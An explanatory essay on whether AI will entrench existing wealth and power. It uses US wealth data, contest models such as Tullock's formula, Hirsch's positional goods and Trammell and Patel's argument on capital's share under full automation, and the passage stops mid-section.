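# Whether AI entrenches existing wealth and power

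## What it means for an advantage to be entrenched

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to hire others to do, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or preparing one side of a negotiation. Companies sell this work by the month or by the task, so those with more money can buy more of it. The question is whether AI will therefore help the people, firms and governments that are already ahead stay ahead, or help others catch up.

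People who expect AI to favour those already ahead argue that income now going to workers will go to the owners of machines, who can then outspend their rivals in court, in the market and in politics, and use each gain to fund the next. Those who doubt this expect competition to lower the price of AI until a small firm can afford most of what a large one can. They also expect newcomers to overtake old companies, and voters to tax part of the gains and spend it on everyone else.

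In *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, given at Yale University, Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned that if a few AI firms come to dominate the market, the wealth of their owners and managers will surge. But he also noted, in passages quoted in The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, that competition has so far kept access to AI fairly broad, and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. Four months earlier, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) had raised the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers would benefit the most. At Yale he left the question open, saying of AI that "no one knows the degree to which its benefits will be shared."

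### Concentration and entrenchment

Much of the public argument confuses concentration with entrenchment. Concentration means that few people, firms or states hold a large share of wealth, income or power at one moment. Entrenchment means that the same holders, or their heirs, keep or extend their lead over time. The opposite of entrenchment is turnover at the top, when newcomers replace the leaders. Concentration and entrenchment can each occur without the other, as an example of a village of five people shows. Ana starts with 40 of the village's 100 units of wealth, and Eva with 8. The table gives four possible outcomes.

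| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eva | Share of the richest | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 40% | 0.31 |
| Each leaves everything to one child | 40 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 40% | 0.31 |
| Eva founds an AI company worth 100 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 108 | 54% | 0.43 |
| Ana's AI investments gain 100 | 140 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 70% | 0.55 |
| Everyone gains, the poorest most | 45 | 36 | 27 | 24 | 18 | 30% | 0.18 |

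The last column shows the Gini coefficient, the most common summary of inequality, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same wealth, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals the sum of the wealth gaps between all pairs of people, divided by the number of people times their total wealth. In the first row, that is 154 / (5 × 100) = 0.308. The coefficient cannot exceed 0.8 with five people, but in a country of millions the maximum is almost 1.

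When the children inherit, the distribution of wealth stays the same. Ana's child is the richest because Ana was the richest. This is entrenchment in its purest form, but the Gini coefficient can't measure it because it depends only on the sizes of the fortunes, not on who holds them. If Ana and Eva swapped fortunes, the coefficient would not change.

Eva's company has the opposite effect. Concentration jumps, but an old fortune loses first place, though it keeps all its wealth. In the next row, the same 100 units of new wealth go to Ana instead, and concentration and entrenchment rise together. People who worry about AI have this outcome in mind, but the evidence they offer often fits Eva's row just as well. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, said at Davos that AI's early gains go to the owners of models, data and infrastructure, as Fortune reported. His remark is about concentration,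 and it bears on entrenchment only if those owners were already rich. The same is true of the new AI fortunes, which are expected to include the first trillionaires, according to the Axios report in Political Wire's *AI Billionaires Brace for Pitchforks* (2026).

In the last row, Ana keeps first place, but she now has two and a half times Eva's wealth, down from five times. Whether to call this entrenchment is partly a matter of taste. A defender of markets would say that Ana's keeping first place hardly matters, since the gains can spread without anyone at the top falling.

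### Income, wealth and power

Wealth, or net worth, is the value of what someone owns at a given moment, minus debts. Income is what someone takes in over a year. Most people's income comes mainly from wages, according to a Stone Center (2025) essay on American fortunes, and their wealth is little more than home equity and a retirement account.

Income inequality and wealth inequality can move in opposite directions, and a single survey shows that they recently did in the United States. Between 2022 and 2025, after inflation, median family income rose 7 percent while average family income fell 6 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) concludes that income inequality decreased slightly. Over the same three years, median net worth fell from $3,800 to $1,700 in the poorest quarter and rose from about $4.15 million to about $4.94 million in the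 richest tenth, according to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*.

Economists also divide a country's income by its source. The labour share is what people receive for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits, and the capital share is what they receive for what they own, as profits, interest and rent. Suppose a translation agency takes in 100, pays its translators 70 and leaves its owners 30. If it lets half the translators go and rents software for 10, then 35 goes to the remaining translators, 10 to the owners of the software and 55 to the owners of the agency. The labour share has fallen from 70 to 35 percent (leaving aside the software company's own staff). In practice, some income is harder to classify. A self-employed plumber earns both kinds in one sum, which statisticians have to split by rule of thumb. Gains in stock prices do not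 count as national income, so a stock market boom can enrich owners without changing the capital share.

A higher capital share makes households more unequal only because few of them own much capital. If the translators owned the agency, they would lose their wages but collect its profits. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the richest 1 percent of American households own about 51 percent of stocks and investment funds, and Fortune puts the bottom half's share of stock market wealth at about 1 percent. Economists therefore watch the American labour share, which fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*.

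Power is the ability to get one's way when others want something else. It is harder to measure than wealth because it has no unit, so researchers use stand-ins such as market share, shareholder votes or campaign spending. These often go with wealth, but not always. A founder with special voting shares can control a company while owning a small part of it. A retired teacher may belong to a pension fund that owns billions in shares and still have no control over the companies it invests in.

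### Where the United States starts

The standard source on American wealth is the Survey of Consumer Finances, for which the Federal Reserve interviews families every three years. Barr said in a speech at Yale that in the 2025 survey the richest 10 percent of households held nearly three quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half held 2 percent, The Tribune reported. He also said the richest 1 percent held nearly $60 trillion, about a third of the total, according to Asianet Newsable.

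A second series, described in the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, helps measure the top 0.1 percent. Its quarterly estimates combine the survey with the balance sheets of the whole economy. Using this series, Beren puts the top 0.1 percent at 15 percent of all household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, and the top 1 percent at 32.5 percent, the highest share since the series began in 1989. By simple arithmetic, the average household in the top 1 percent owns about 700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half.

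Both measures leave out public pensions, which matter to most families. The Congressional Budget Office's *Trends in the Distribution of Family Wealth, 1989 to 2022* counts expected Social Security benefits as wealth, which makes the distribution look less unequal.

| Measure | Date | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Consumer Finances (Barr) | 2025 | nearly 75% | about 33% | – | 2% |
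| Distributional Financial Accounts (Beren) | mid-2026 | 68.9% | 32.5% | 15% | 2.3% |
| With Social Security (Congressional Budget Office) | 2022 | 60% | 27% | – | 6% |

The choice of measure also affects the trend. With Social Security included, the bottom half held 6 percent of wealth in both 1989 and 2022. Without it, their share fell from 3.5 percent in 1989 to under 1 percent after the housing crash, and has only partly recovered. The wider measure is clearly better for judging old-age security. But nobody can sell a future Social Security cheque, borrow against it or use it to hire lawyers, so the narrower measures are better for judging who can buy machine work and influence.

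Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in wealth at the top mainly to three years of stock market gains. A fall in the market could reverse those gains.

In France, the combined wealth of the 500 richest people rose from 6 percent of the country's yearly output in 1996 to 42 percent in 2025. This measure is cruder than the American percentages and not directly comparable with them, because it divides a stock of wealth by a year's output, but both have risen.

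### How to tell whether a lead lasts

All of these figures describe concentration. Showing entrenchment requires data that follow the same families over time, and the 2025 survey does not provide them. AframNews' *Black Family Wealth Falls 25% as Racial Gap Widens, Fed Finds* explains that the survey questions a new sample of roughly 4,300 families each time. It therefore cannot show what Money Talks News reports, that families who started with lower net worth often saw their wealth decline while families with more made some of the largest gains. The poorest quarter in 2025 is poorer than the poorest quarter was in 2022, but many of the families in it may be different.

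Age differences also make it harder to tell inequality from entrenched advantage. Households headed by someone aged 75 or over had a median net worth of $504,000 in 2025, compared with $33,000 for those headed by someone under 35, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. If every family moved from the lower figure to the higher one as it aged, wealth would look very unequal in any single year, but no family would have a lasting advantage over another.

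The direct remedy is to follow the same people and compare their ranks. One measure is the share of the richest tenth who are still in the richest tenth ten years later. That share would be about 10 percent if a lottery reassigned all places, and 100 percent under complete entrenchment. Another is the rank correlation, which is 1 when everybody keeps their place and around 0 when old ranks do not predict new ones. But ranks ignore how far apart people are in wealth. In the village of five, the correlation is 1 both when Ana's investments gain 100 and when everyone gains and her share shrinks to 30 percent. It drops to 0 when Eva's company takes off, because her rise moves the other four down one place each. Data errors can also distort both measures, because a family that misreports its wealth in one year appears to have moved.

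Links between parents and children cover a longer stretch. Economists usually fit an equation of the form

ln(child's wealth) = a + β × ln(parent's wealth)

where ln is the natural logarithm and β gives the fraction of a proportional lead that passes to the next generation. Take a β of 0.4, chosen only for illustration. If one parent has ten times the wealth of another, the expected ratio between their children is 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Between the grandchildren it is about 1.4, provided that grandparents have no influence of their own. At a β of 1 the lead would never shrink.

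Researchers cannot measure β well until the children reach middle age, and large bequests often come even later. AI chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so nobody will have a β for the age of AI for decades. β is also an average over the whole population, so a country's β can be modest even if a few hundred families at the very top never lose their place. The logarithm is undefined for families with zero or negative net wealth, so researchers must drop them or treat them by some other rule.

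Comparing groups avoids part of the waiting. Macro Roundup, a digest by the investor Edward Conard, summarizes a paper on immigrants who reached the United States around 1900 with almost no wealth. Most came from Southern and Eastern Europe, and households of that ancestry are now wealthier on average than those descended from earlier arrivals from Northwestern Europe. This is evidence against the idea that a head start in wealth lasts forever, but the pattern does not hold for every group. AframNews reports that in 2025 the median White family had $332,100 in wealth and the median Black family $36,800, a ratio of nine to one. A group can also catch up on average while the richest families within each group keep their position.

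Rich lists, the yearly rankings of the largest fortunes that magazines publish, include those families by name. The usual test is to count how many names on one list are still there ten or twenty years later. But a fortune divided among four heirs may drop off the list although the family is as rich as ever, which makes turnover look higher than it is. A newcomer may have had wealthy parents, or old money behind the company, which the list doesn't show. The entry threshold can also rise, so someone like Ana can lose her place without losing any money. The total value of the fortunes doesn't measure survival either. The 500 largest French fortunes now equal 42 percent of output, and that figure would be the same whether all 500 families or none of them had been on the list in 1996.

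The last common measure is the survival of leading firms, for example how many of a country's ten largest companies are still among the ten largest twenty years later. Mergers and name changes complicate the count, but the bigger difficulty is that owners can move their money between firms. A family can sell its shares in a newspaper group and buy shares in the AI company that takes away the newspaper's readers. The ranking of firms then shows turnover at the top, even though the family has kept its place. A change among leading firms is therefore evidence about owners only if someone has checked who held the shares on both dates.

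## Solvable and contested parts of a task

Money keeps a family or firm ahead only while it buys something that others cannot match. Whether work done by AI gives them that advantage depends on the task. Someone who needs a correct tax return gains nothing by paying more for one that is equally correct, but someone suing a competitor can gain from every improvement in their case, unless the competitor's case improves just as much.

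Most tasks have a solvable part and a contested part. The solvable part has a sufficient answer, and once that is reached, spending more adds little, whatever others do. In the contested part, the result depends on doing better than a rival. These labels are not standard, though several older ideas in economics come close to them. The contested share, or c, is the fraction of a task's value that depends on outdoing rivals. It is close to 0 for a vaccination and 1 for a chess match played for prize money.

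"Solvable" describes what the buyer needs, whether or not a machine can provide it. Cleaning a hotel room is solvable even if no robot can do it, because the guest only needs the room to be clean. Searching old court rulings is easy for software, but it is contested in a lawsuit because each side is searching in order to beat the other.

People call a question contested when the parties are rivals or when they disagree about what a good answer would be, but only rivalry counts towards c. Two chess players are complete rivals and agree exactly on what counts as winning. A family deciding whether to keep a dying relative on a ventilator may disagree bitterly, but nobody is competing for a prize, and a bigger budget would not settle the matter. Disagreement still matters indirectly, because presentation counts for more when judges share no clear standard, and money can buy better presentation.

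### Positional goods and zero-sum work

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch divided the whole economy along similar lines. The material economy produces things that become more plentiful as productivity rises, such as good food and flushing toilets. The positional economy consists of things that stay scarce however productive a country becomes, such as Rembrandts, land by the sea and jobs at the top of an organisation. Lee (2016), *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, gives the example that growth can provide every family with a car but not with a holiday home in the Hamptons or a place at Harvard.

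*What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs a short definition from Hirsch's book, since Hirsch never gave one himself: a positional good is a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. Since the supply can't expand, people get such goods by rank. Two houses in a sought-after street go to the two households able and willing to pay the most, and doubling everyone's income would not change which two. Jobs go to people ranked by qualifications, so when more people compete, employers ask for more education and applicants spend more years pursuing the same jobs. The Harvard Crimson's review of the book, *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), compares this to a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe to see better, and is soon copied by the whole crowd.

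The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use the term differently, as Tyssedal explains. They call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how much of it the owner has compared with other people, and their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. These are mostly means of competing, while Hirsch meant the prizes people compete for. Both meanings are useful for thinking about AI. A company can sell as much AI legal work as people will pay for, but more legal work doesn't let both sides win a lawsuit.

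Hirsch concluded that growth would end in frustration because people who have enough food and clothing start competing for things that growth can't supply. Lee accepts that supply is limited but finds the conclusion needlessly gloomy. Tyssedal calls "zero-sum" only a rough description of positional competition because some of the limits can be eased. For example, a town can add a few houses without ruining the neighbourhood, or build a new road to relieve a crowded one.

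In 1980, the American economist Gordon Tullock published a game in which two players bid for a political favour worth the same known sum to both. A higher bid improves a player's chances, and neither player gets the money back. Economists call this spending rent-seeking because it goes into capturing income instead of producing anything new. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) state that in the version economists study most, each player does best by bidding a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half of it.

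In *Capitalism in the age of robots*, a lecture at Johns Hopkins University, Adair Turner (2018) asked what happens to such rivalry as machines take over more of the useful work. He imagined 100 farmers who become twice as productive, so that 50 of them can grow the same amount of food. Of the other 50, half become criminals and half become police officers who protect the farmers from the criminals, so everyone is still busy but there is no more food than before.

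Turner thought that much of a modern economy is partly zero-sum. His examples include divorce lawyers, tax advisers and the officials who check their work, advertisers, lobbyists and some financial traders. If both spouses hire better divorce lawyers, the improvement cancels out. Automation therefore affects this work differently from work such as farming. A farm that doubles its productivity needs fewer workers, because people want only so much food. Lawyers with software that finds every relevant precedent may just research each case more intensively, and Turner saw "literally no limit" to the processing power they might use. He expected a growing share of human effort to go into zero-sum work.

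His argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and a list of occupations, and he doesn't measure how much of their work is zero-sum. He also assumes that people will still supply the judgment when machines do the research. If software takes over the judgment too, the contest can continue as before, with the fees going to the software's owners instead of lawyers. A contest can also benefit people outside it. A court may reach the truth more often when both sides are well prepared, and Turner himself preferred a world in which political ideas compete, even if spending more on the competition doesn't improve the outcome.

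### Three tasks taken apart

Turner noted that a single activity can be partly productive and partly a competition over who gets what share. Separating these parts within each task is therefore more informative than classifying whole occupations as one or the other.

| Task | Solvable part | Contested part |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Finding the law that applies; filing the right papers on time; adding up the damages | Persuading the judge; outlasting the other side; getting the better settlement |
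| Job application | Meeting the stated requirements; writing a clear and accurate CV | Ranking above the other applicants |
| Medical diagnosis | Identifying the illness and a treatment that works | Getting an early appointment with a scarce specialist |

The value of a lawsuit depends heavily on both its solvable and its contested parts. Someone who misses the deadline for a reply can lose without any argument, so a cheap program that files the papers on time may greatly help a tenant who has no lawyer. It helps much less if the tenant already has competent help and the landlord has a better legal team.

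In a job application, the employer usually sees only the finished product and has to guess what kind of effort produced it. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model this as a contest in which applicants divide their effort between mechanistic and creative work. Mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code, follows known rules and needs no special talent. Creative effort means framing the problem or finding a new approach, and able applicants get more out of it. AI makes mechanistic effort far more productive. In the model, employers can still tell applicants apart as long as the test rewards enough creative work. Once AI is good enough to crowd out creative effort, strong and weak applicants submit work of the same quality, and employers can no longer use the test to tell them apart.

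Qiu and colleagues checked part of this against nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions. They used a language model to identify the techniques in each program and validated its labels with human checks. In their regressions, stronger contestants put in roughly 50 percent more creative effort than weaker ones, but about the same mechanistic effort. The competitions took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the data support the account of how tests work without AI but can't show whether tests break down with it.

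Applicants use mechanistic effort to overtake each other, so it is not the same as the solvable part of a task. Qiu and colleagues find that competition pushes weaker applicants to put in more mechanistic effort than they would without rivals. For example, an applicant who repeatedly uses AI to polish an application is doing automatable work to compete with other applicants.

Diagnosis is mostly solvable, because one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing away from the next patient's. A billionaire with pneumonia needs the same antibiotic as anyone else. Patients do compete when something needed for the diagnosis is scarce, such as a specialist's time. Brighouse and Swift would add that good health also helps people compete for jobs, which makes even medicine contested in small part, though this hardly gives anyone a reason to want others to be ill.

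### A contest in numbers

To see how these shares affect a lead, one needs a rule that turns spending into results. Tullock's formula is the usual choice. If A spends x_A and B spends x_B, then

A's chance of winning = x_A^r / (x_A^r + x_B^r)

and B wins otherwise. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a lead in spending turns into a higher chance of winning. At r = 0 spending would have no effect and the contest would be a coin toss. With budgets of 10 and 1, A wins 76 percent of the time at r = 0.5, 91 percent at r = 1 and 99 percent at r = 2. As r grows without limit, the bigger spender always wins. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea applies to lawsuits, election campaigns, strikes and wars, and that the result can stand either for a chance of winning everything or for a share of the prize.

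The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A starts with a budget of 10 and B with 1. Each round brings a total value of 100. A and B split the solvable value equally, because both can afford a sufficient answer, and the formula divides the contested value. Both use their whole budget in the contest but keep it for the next round, as they would a staff or a machine, and add all their income to it.

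| r | c | A's income | B's income | A's budget as a multiple of B's afterwards | Gap between budgets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 1.6 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 82.7 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 74.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 10 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 59.8 | 40.2 | 1.7 | 28.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 89.2 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 87.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 94.1 | 5.9 | 15.1 | 97.2 |

In the first row, the solvable value is 80, so each side gets 40. A wins ten elevenths of the remaining 20, about 18, and B gets about 2. A ends with about 58 and B with about 42.

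At r = 1, the ratio between the budgets never rises above 10 to 1. A has ten times B's budget and wins ten times as much of the contested value, so the ratio stays the same if all the value is contested and falls if any is shared equally. At r = 2, A wins a hundred times as much of the contested value as B, but the ratio grows only if the contested share, c, exceeds about 0.83, because B's half of the solvable value is so large relative to B's starting budget.

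The absolute gap was 9 at the start and grows in every row, including the first, where the ratio drops to 1.6. Someone who measures the gap and someone who measures the ratio could therefore disagree about whether A is pulling away, even when they use the same figures.

When the rounds are repeated with r = 2, a lead slowly disappears if c is below one half. If c is above one half, the lead approaches a fixed ratio and stays there. With c at 0.7, that ratio is about 4.4 to 1, whether A began with twice or ten times B's budget. With c at 0.9, it is about 18 to 1.

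The incomes in the table are averages, but many contests have a single winner. At r = 1, B wins about one time in eleven, and with c at 0.8, a win would leave B with 91 and A with 20. Low decisiveness therefore allows some turnover at the top, while at r = 2 B wins only about once in a hundred rounds.

The equal split is the assumption that matters most. It suits a service that both sides use, like a cheap and reliable program for tax returns, but part of the solvable value goes to whoever owns the machines. If all of it goes to owners in proportion to their wealth, A receives ten elevenths of the solvable value too. At r = 1, the ratio then stays at 10 to 1 for every value of c. When r exceeds 1, any contested share widens the ratio. At r = 2 and c = 0.2, one round raises it from 10 to about 12, whereas the equal split lowered it to 1.7. At c = 0.8, it rises to about 30 instead of falling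 to 8.4.

Who receives the solvable value matters as much as how large the contested share is. When software does solvable work, buyers pay less, but the people who used to sell that work lose their fees. Suppose a lawyer used to charge 300 for a simple will and a program now produces it for 10. The client saves 290 and the lawyer loses 300. This narrows the gap between them if most clients are poorer than the lawyer, but the same change widens the gap when the seller is a freelance translator and the buyer is a multinational company. If competition among software companies is weak, the price may settle nearer 250 than 10, and most of the saving then goes to shareholders and adds to the capital share.

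### What sets the speed

How quickly money entrenches a lead depends first on how easily the solvable and contested parts of a task can be separated. If a client can buy the routine papers from a program and hire a lawyer only for the hearing, cheap AI immediately lowers the cost of the papers, but a law firm that sells both as a package can keep charging the old price. The employer in Qiu and colleagues' model has a similar problem, since a single overall score doesn't show which part of the work was good.

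Buyers also need to know when to stop spending. When a program passes all its tests or a sum adds up, the buyer can see that spending more is pointless. Without such a check, a worried client may keep paying for research in case something is missing, and a task with a sufficient answer can then cost as much as a contest. Better checking tools can therefore enlarge the solvable part in practice, even if the task itself stays the same.

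In the contested part, the outcome depends mostly on how much performance money can buy. If the most expensive AI model prepares a negotiation only slightly better than a cheap one, r is low and the richer side gets little for its money. One way to measure this is to have AI agents negotiate against each other. Older experiments with people suggest that the rich don't automatically pull ahead. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in *The Paradox of Power*, report that the poorer side in a power struggle often improves its relative position, because it has reason to commit a larger share of its resources to the fight. The richer side improves its relative position only when decisiveness is high enough. The numerical example probably overstates A's advantage, because it assumes both sides commit everything, which leaves B no way to fight harder.

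People also spend more on a contest when it is more decisive. Baye and colleagues discuss an experiment by Millner and Pratt in which pairs of people competed for a prize of 8 dollars. Together, the two players spent an average of 56 percent of the prize at an exponent of 1 and 84 percent at an exponent of 3. The simple formula had predicted 150 percent at an exponent of 3, but Baye and colleagues proved that this prediction came from misapplying the theory. Together, rational players never spend more than the prize on average, since each of them can always stay out.

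Tullock's formula depends on the ratio of the two budgets, which matters a great deal for AI. If machine work becomes ten times cheaper for both sides, spending of 10 and 1 buys what 100 and 10 used to buy, and the odds stay the same. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference counts:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x_B − x_A)))

where k expresses how much each unit of the lead is worth. Take k = 0.1, again only as an illustration. At 10 against 1, A wins 71 percent of the time, less than under Tullock's formula. At 100 against 10, A wins more than 99.9 percent of the time. Cheaper AI would then make the richer side almost unbeatable without any change in relative wealth. The widening gap in the earlier table would also be a real threat to B, even in the rows where the ratio falls.

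Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form suits contests under nearly ideal conditions, where both sides have full information and the weaker side has no refuge. The difference form suits contests where information is poor, the weaker side has a refuge and the winner gets tired, and it gives even a side that spends nothing some chance of winning. Lawsuits seem to have features of each. A defendant who ignores a claim may lose everything, as in the ratio form, but a creditor who wins in court may still find it too expensive to collect. Neither formula fits every dispute, so a forecast that relies on only one of them may be unreliable.

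Spending limits can reduce the advantage of money even when spending strongly affects who wins. If a rule stopped A from spending more than 2 against B's 1, A's chance of winning would fall from 91 to 67 percent at r = 1 and from 99 to 80 percent at r = 2. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) shows another benefit of limits. In its contest, equal players pay for each attempt and submit only their best, much as someone might ask an AI program for many drafts and use one. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and each attempt costs 1. Without a limit, each player keeps trying until they get a result in the top 2 percent, which takes 50 attempts on average, so together they spend the entire prize. If attempts become ten times cheaper, each player makes 500 on average and they still spend the entire prize. With a limit on the number of attempts, they keep some of it.

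A limit works only if it covers what wins the contest. A court can restrict a written argument to thirty pages, but the richer side can still have software write a thousand versions and test each one on simulated judges. Turner supported some measures of this kind, such as changes to American rules on injury claims and taxes on financial trading. He doubted they would stop the growth of zero-sum work, because people would keep competing for status and disagreeing about how to share resources.

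### Where the scheme is weak

The numerical example treats c as fixed, but the boundary between the solvable and contested parts moves. When AI gives every applicant a flawless cover letter, the letter becomes solvable and no longer helps anyone stand out, so applicants compete on something else, such as live interviews. Qiu and colleagues report that technology and law firms have increasingly replaced take-home tests with supervised ones. Whether such a change favours people who are already ahead depends on what applicants compete on next. A supervised test with the same tools for everyone may help a talented outsider, while competition through unpaid internships would favour families who can support their children during them, much as the lengthening of education did in Hirsch's account.

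The contested share of spending can also grow when nothing has got worse. Suppose a client pays 80 for paperwork and 20 for argument in court, and software cuts the price of the paperwork to 8. The argument now makes up 71 percent of the bill instead of 20 percent, but the client gets the same paperwork and the same argument and saves 72. Growth in zero-sum work as a share of all spending, which Turner expected, would therefore be weak evidence of harm by itself. Better measures would be the total amount spent on such work and who wins.

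In many tasks the parts depend on each other, so their values can't simply be added up. Research into precedents has a sufficient answer for a routine claim, but in a difficult case a lawyer may find the winning argument only by reading one more ruling. A failure in the solvable part can also make the contested part worthless, as when a lawyer files a strong case after the deadline. This dependence sometimes favours the poorer side. Under Tullock's formula, someone who can't afford to take part at all has no chance against a rival who spends anything. If cheap AI lets that person spend the equivalent of 1 against the rival's 10, the chance rises to 9 percent at r = 1. That is still low, but it may be enough to make a rich opponent offer a settlement.

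Rivals' spending can cancel out as well. The economist Tom Cunningham, in a draft essay that he calls "enormously loose", considers two equal rivals at r = 1. Each buys effort equal to the prize divided by four times the price of effort. For a prize of 100 and a price of 1, each buys 25 units. If AI cuts the price to 0.1, each buys 250 units. The odds remain even, and each still pays 25. Both rivals put all the savings into fighting harder, as Turner predicted for lawyers. Neither entrenches a lead over the other, but both keep paying the companies that sell the tools. If the same few companies supply every lawsuit and every election campaign, their owners can get richer whoever wins.

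More effort on both sides can also shift the odds towards the attacker or the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe conjectured in 2019, in a passage that Cunningham quotes, that growing investment favours the attacker while the amounts are small and the defender once they are large. To see why, again with invented numbers, suppose a contract has 20 loopholes, each side finds them independently, and the defender closes those it finds. If each side finds 10 percent of them, the attacker finds an average of 1.8 that are still open. That average rises to five if each side finds half, but falls to about one if each finds 95 percent. Because the number of loopholes is limited, a defender who can afford to find them all no longer needs to outspend the attacker, and the contested task has become solvable.

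Cunningham argues that whether AI favours attack or defence depends on what the defender can do. A programmer who finds a security flaw can fix it for good, so Cunningham expects better search on both sides to favour the defence. A defender who can only watch weak points runs out of attention, and better search then favours the attacker. Attackers also have the advantage in forgery when defenders can judge only by appearance, because a fake that looks perfect will pass. He therefore guesses that AI will help defenders protect servers from break-ins, but will help attackers who send personalised fraudulent emails. These are predictions from simple models, and he admits that a full theory would need much more work.

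Even a reliable advantage for defenders wouldn't settle who benefits, because both rich and poor people have something to defend. Defenders include a tenant fighting an eviction and a small company whose larger rival accuses it of patent infringement, but also a large company guarding its market against newcomers and a wealthy family whose tax arrangements the government wants to challenge. Cheap tools that close every gap in a defender's case would protect the family's fortune as effectively as the tenant's home.

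## How income could move from workers to owners, and fortunes compound

When software takes over solvable work, the savings can go to its buyers or its owners. If most go to the owners, the rich can stay ahead without outspending anyone in court. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all work, the people who are richest at that moment, or their heirs, will eventually own almost everything unless governments agree on a steep global tax on capital.

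The title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until a war or other shock interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think his argument is wrong about the past but probably right about the future.

### Why capital accumulation has corrected itself

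Capital here means everything productive apart from labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors. A second pair of scissors is a useful spare, but a tenth adds almost nothing. When owners add equipment faster than the workforce grows, each new piece earns less than the last, and employers bid up wages as they compete for people to operate it. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to a group that owns every oasis in a desert. Each can earn more by digging a new well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before.

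How quickly the return falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using about 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only about 5 percent more, σ is 0.5. A standard formula links σ to the division of income:

capital share / labour share = (α/(1−α)) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

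Here α is the starting capital share, and K/L is capital per worker as a multiple of its starting level. If the capital share starts at one third, owners receive half as much as workers, a ratio of 0.5. If capital per worker then grows tenfold and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and the capital share to about 5 percent. If σ = 2 instead, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to about 1.58 and the capital share to about 61 percent. The table adds other values, holding technology and the number of workers constant.

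| σ | Capital share after a tenfold rise in K/L | Capital share after a hundredfold rise | Owners' total income after a tenfold rise | Wages after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% | × 0.2 | × 2.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | 83% | × 5.4 | × 1.7 |
| 5 | 76% | 95% | × 8.1 | × 1.3 |

In the first row, owners have ten times as much capital but earn a fifth of what they used to. Wages rise in every row, even where the labour share collapses, because the growth in output more than offsets workers' smaller share of it.

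Most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also cite studies of individual firms and industries, and a comparison of advanced economies in which countries with more capital per worker tended to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries. If machines could already multiply without more workers, each technical advance should have raised the growth rate permanently.

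Piketty's main evidence for a high σ was that Britain and France had both less capital relative to output and a smaller capital share in the mid-twentieth century. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They add that, according to a 2014 paper by Rognlie, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions once housing is excluded and depreciation and prices are properly counted. The evidence as a whole favours Trammell and Patel. But it all comes from machines that needed people to run them, so it can't be used to predict σ for machines that run without people.

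### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. If robots can build, run and repair other robots, a shortage of workers would not pull down the return on capital. Owners could keep adding machines without making existing ones nearly worthless, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 percent.

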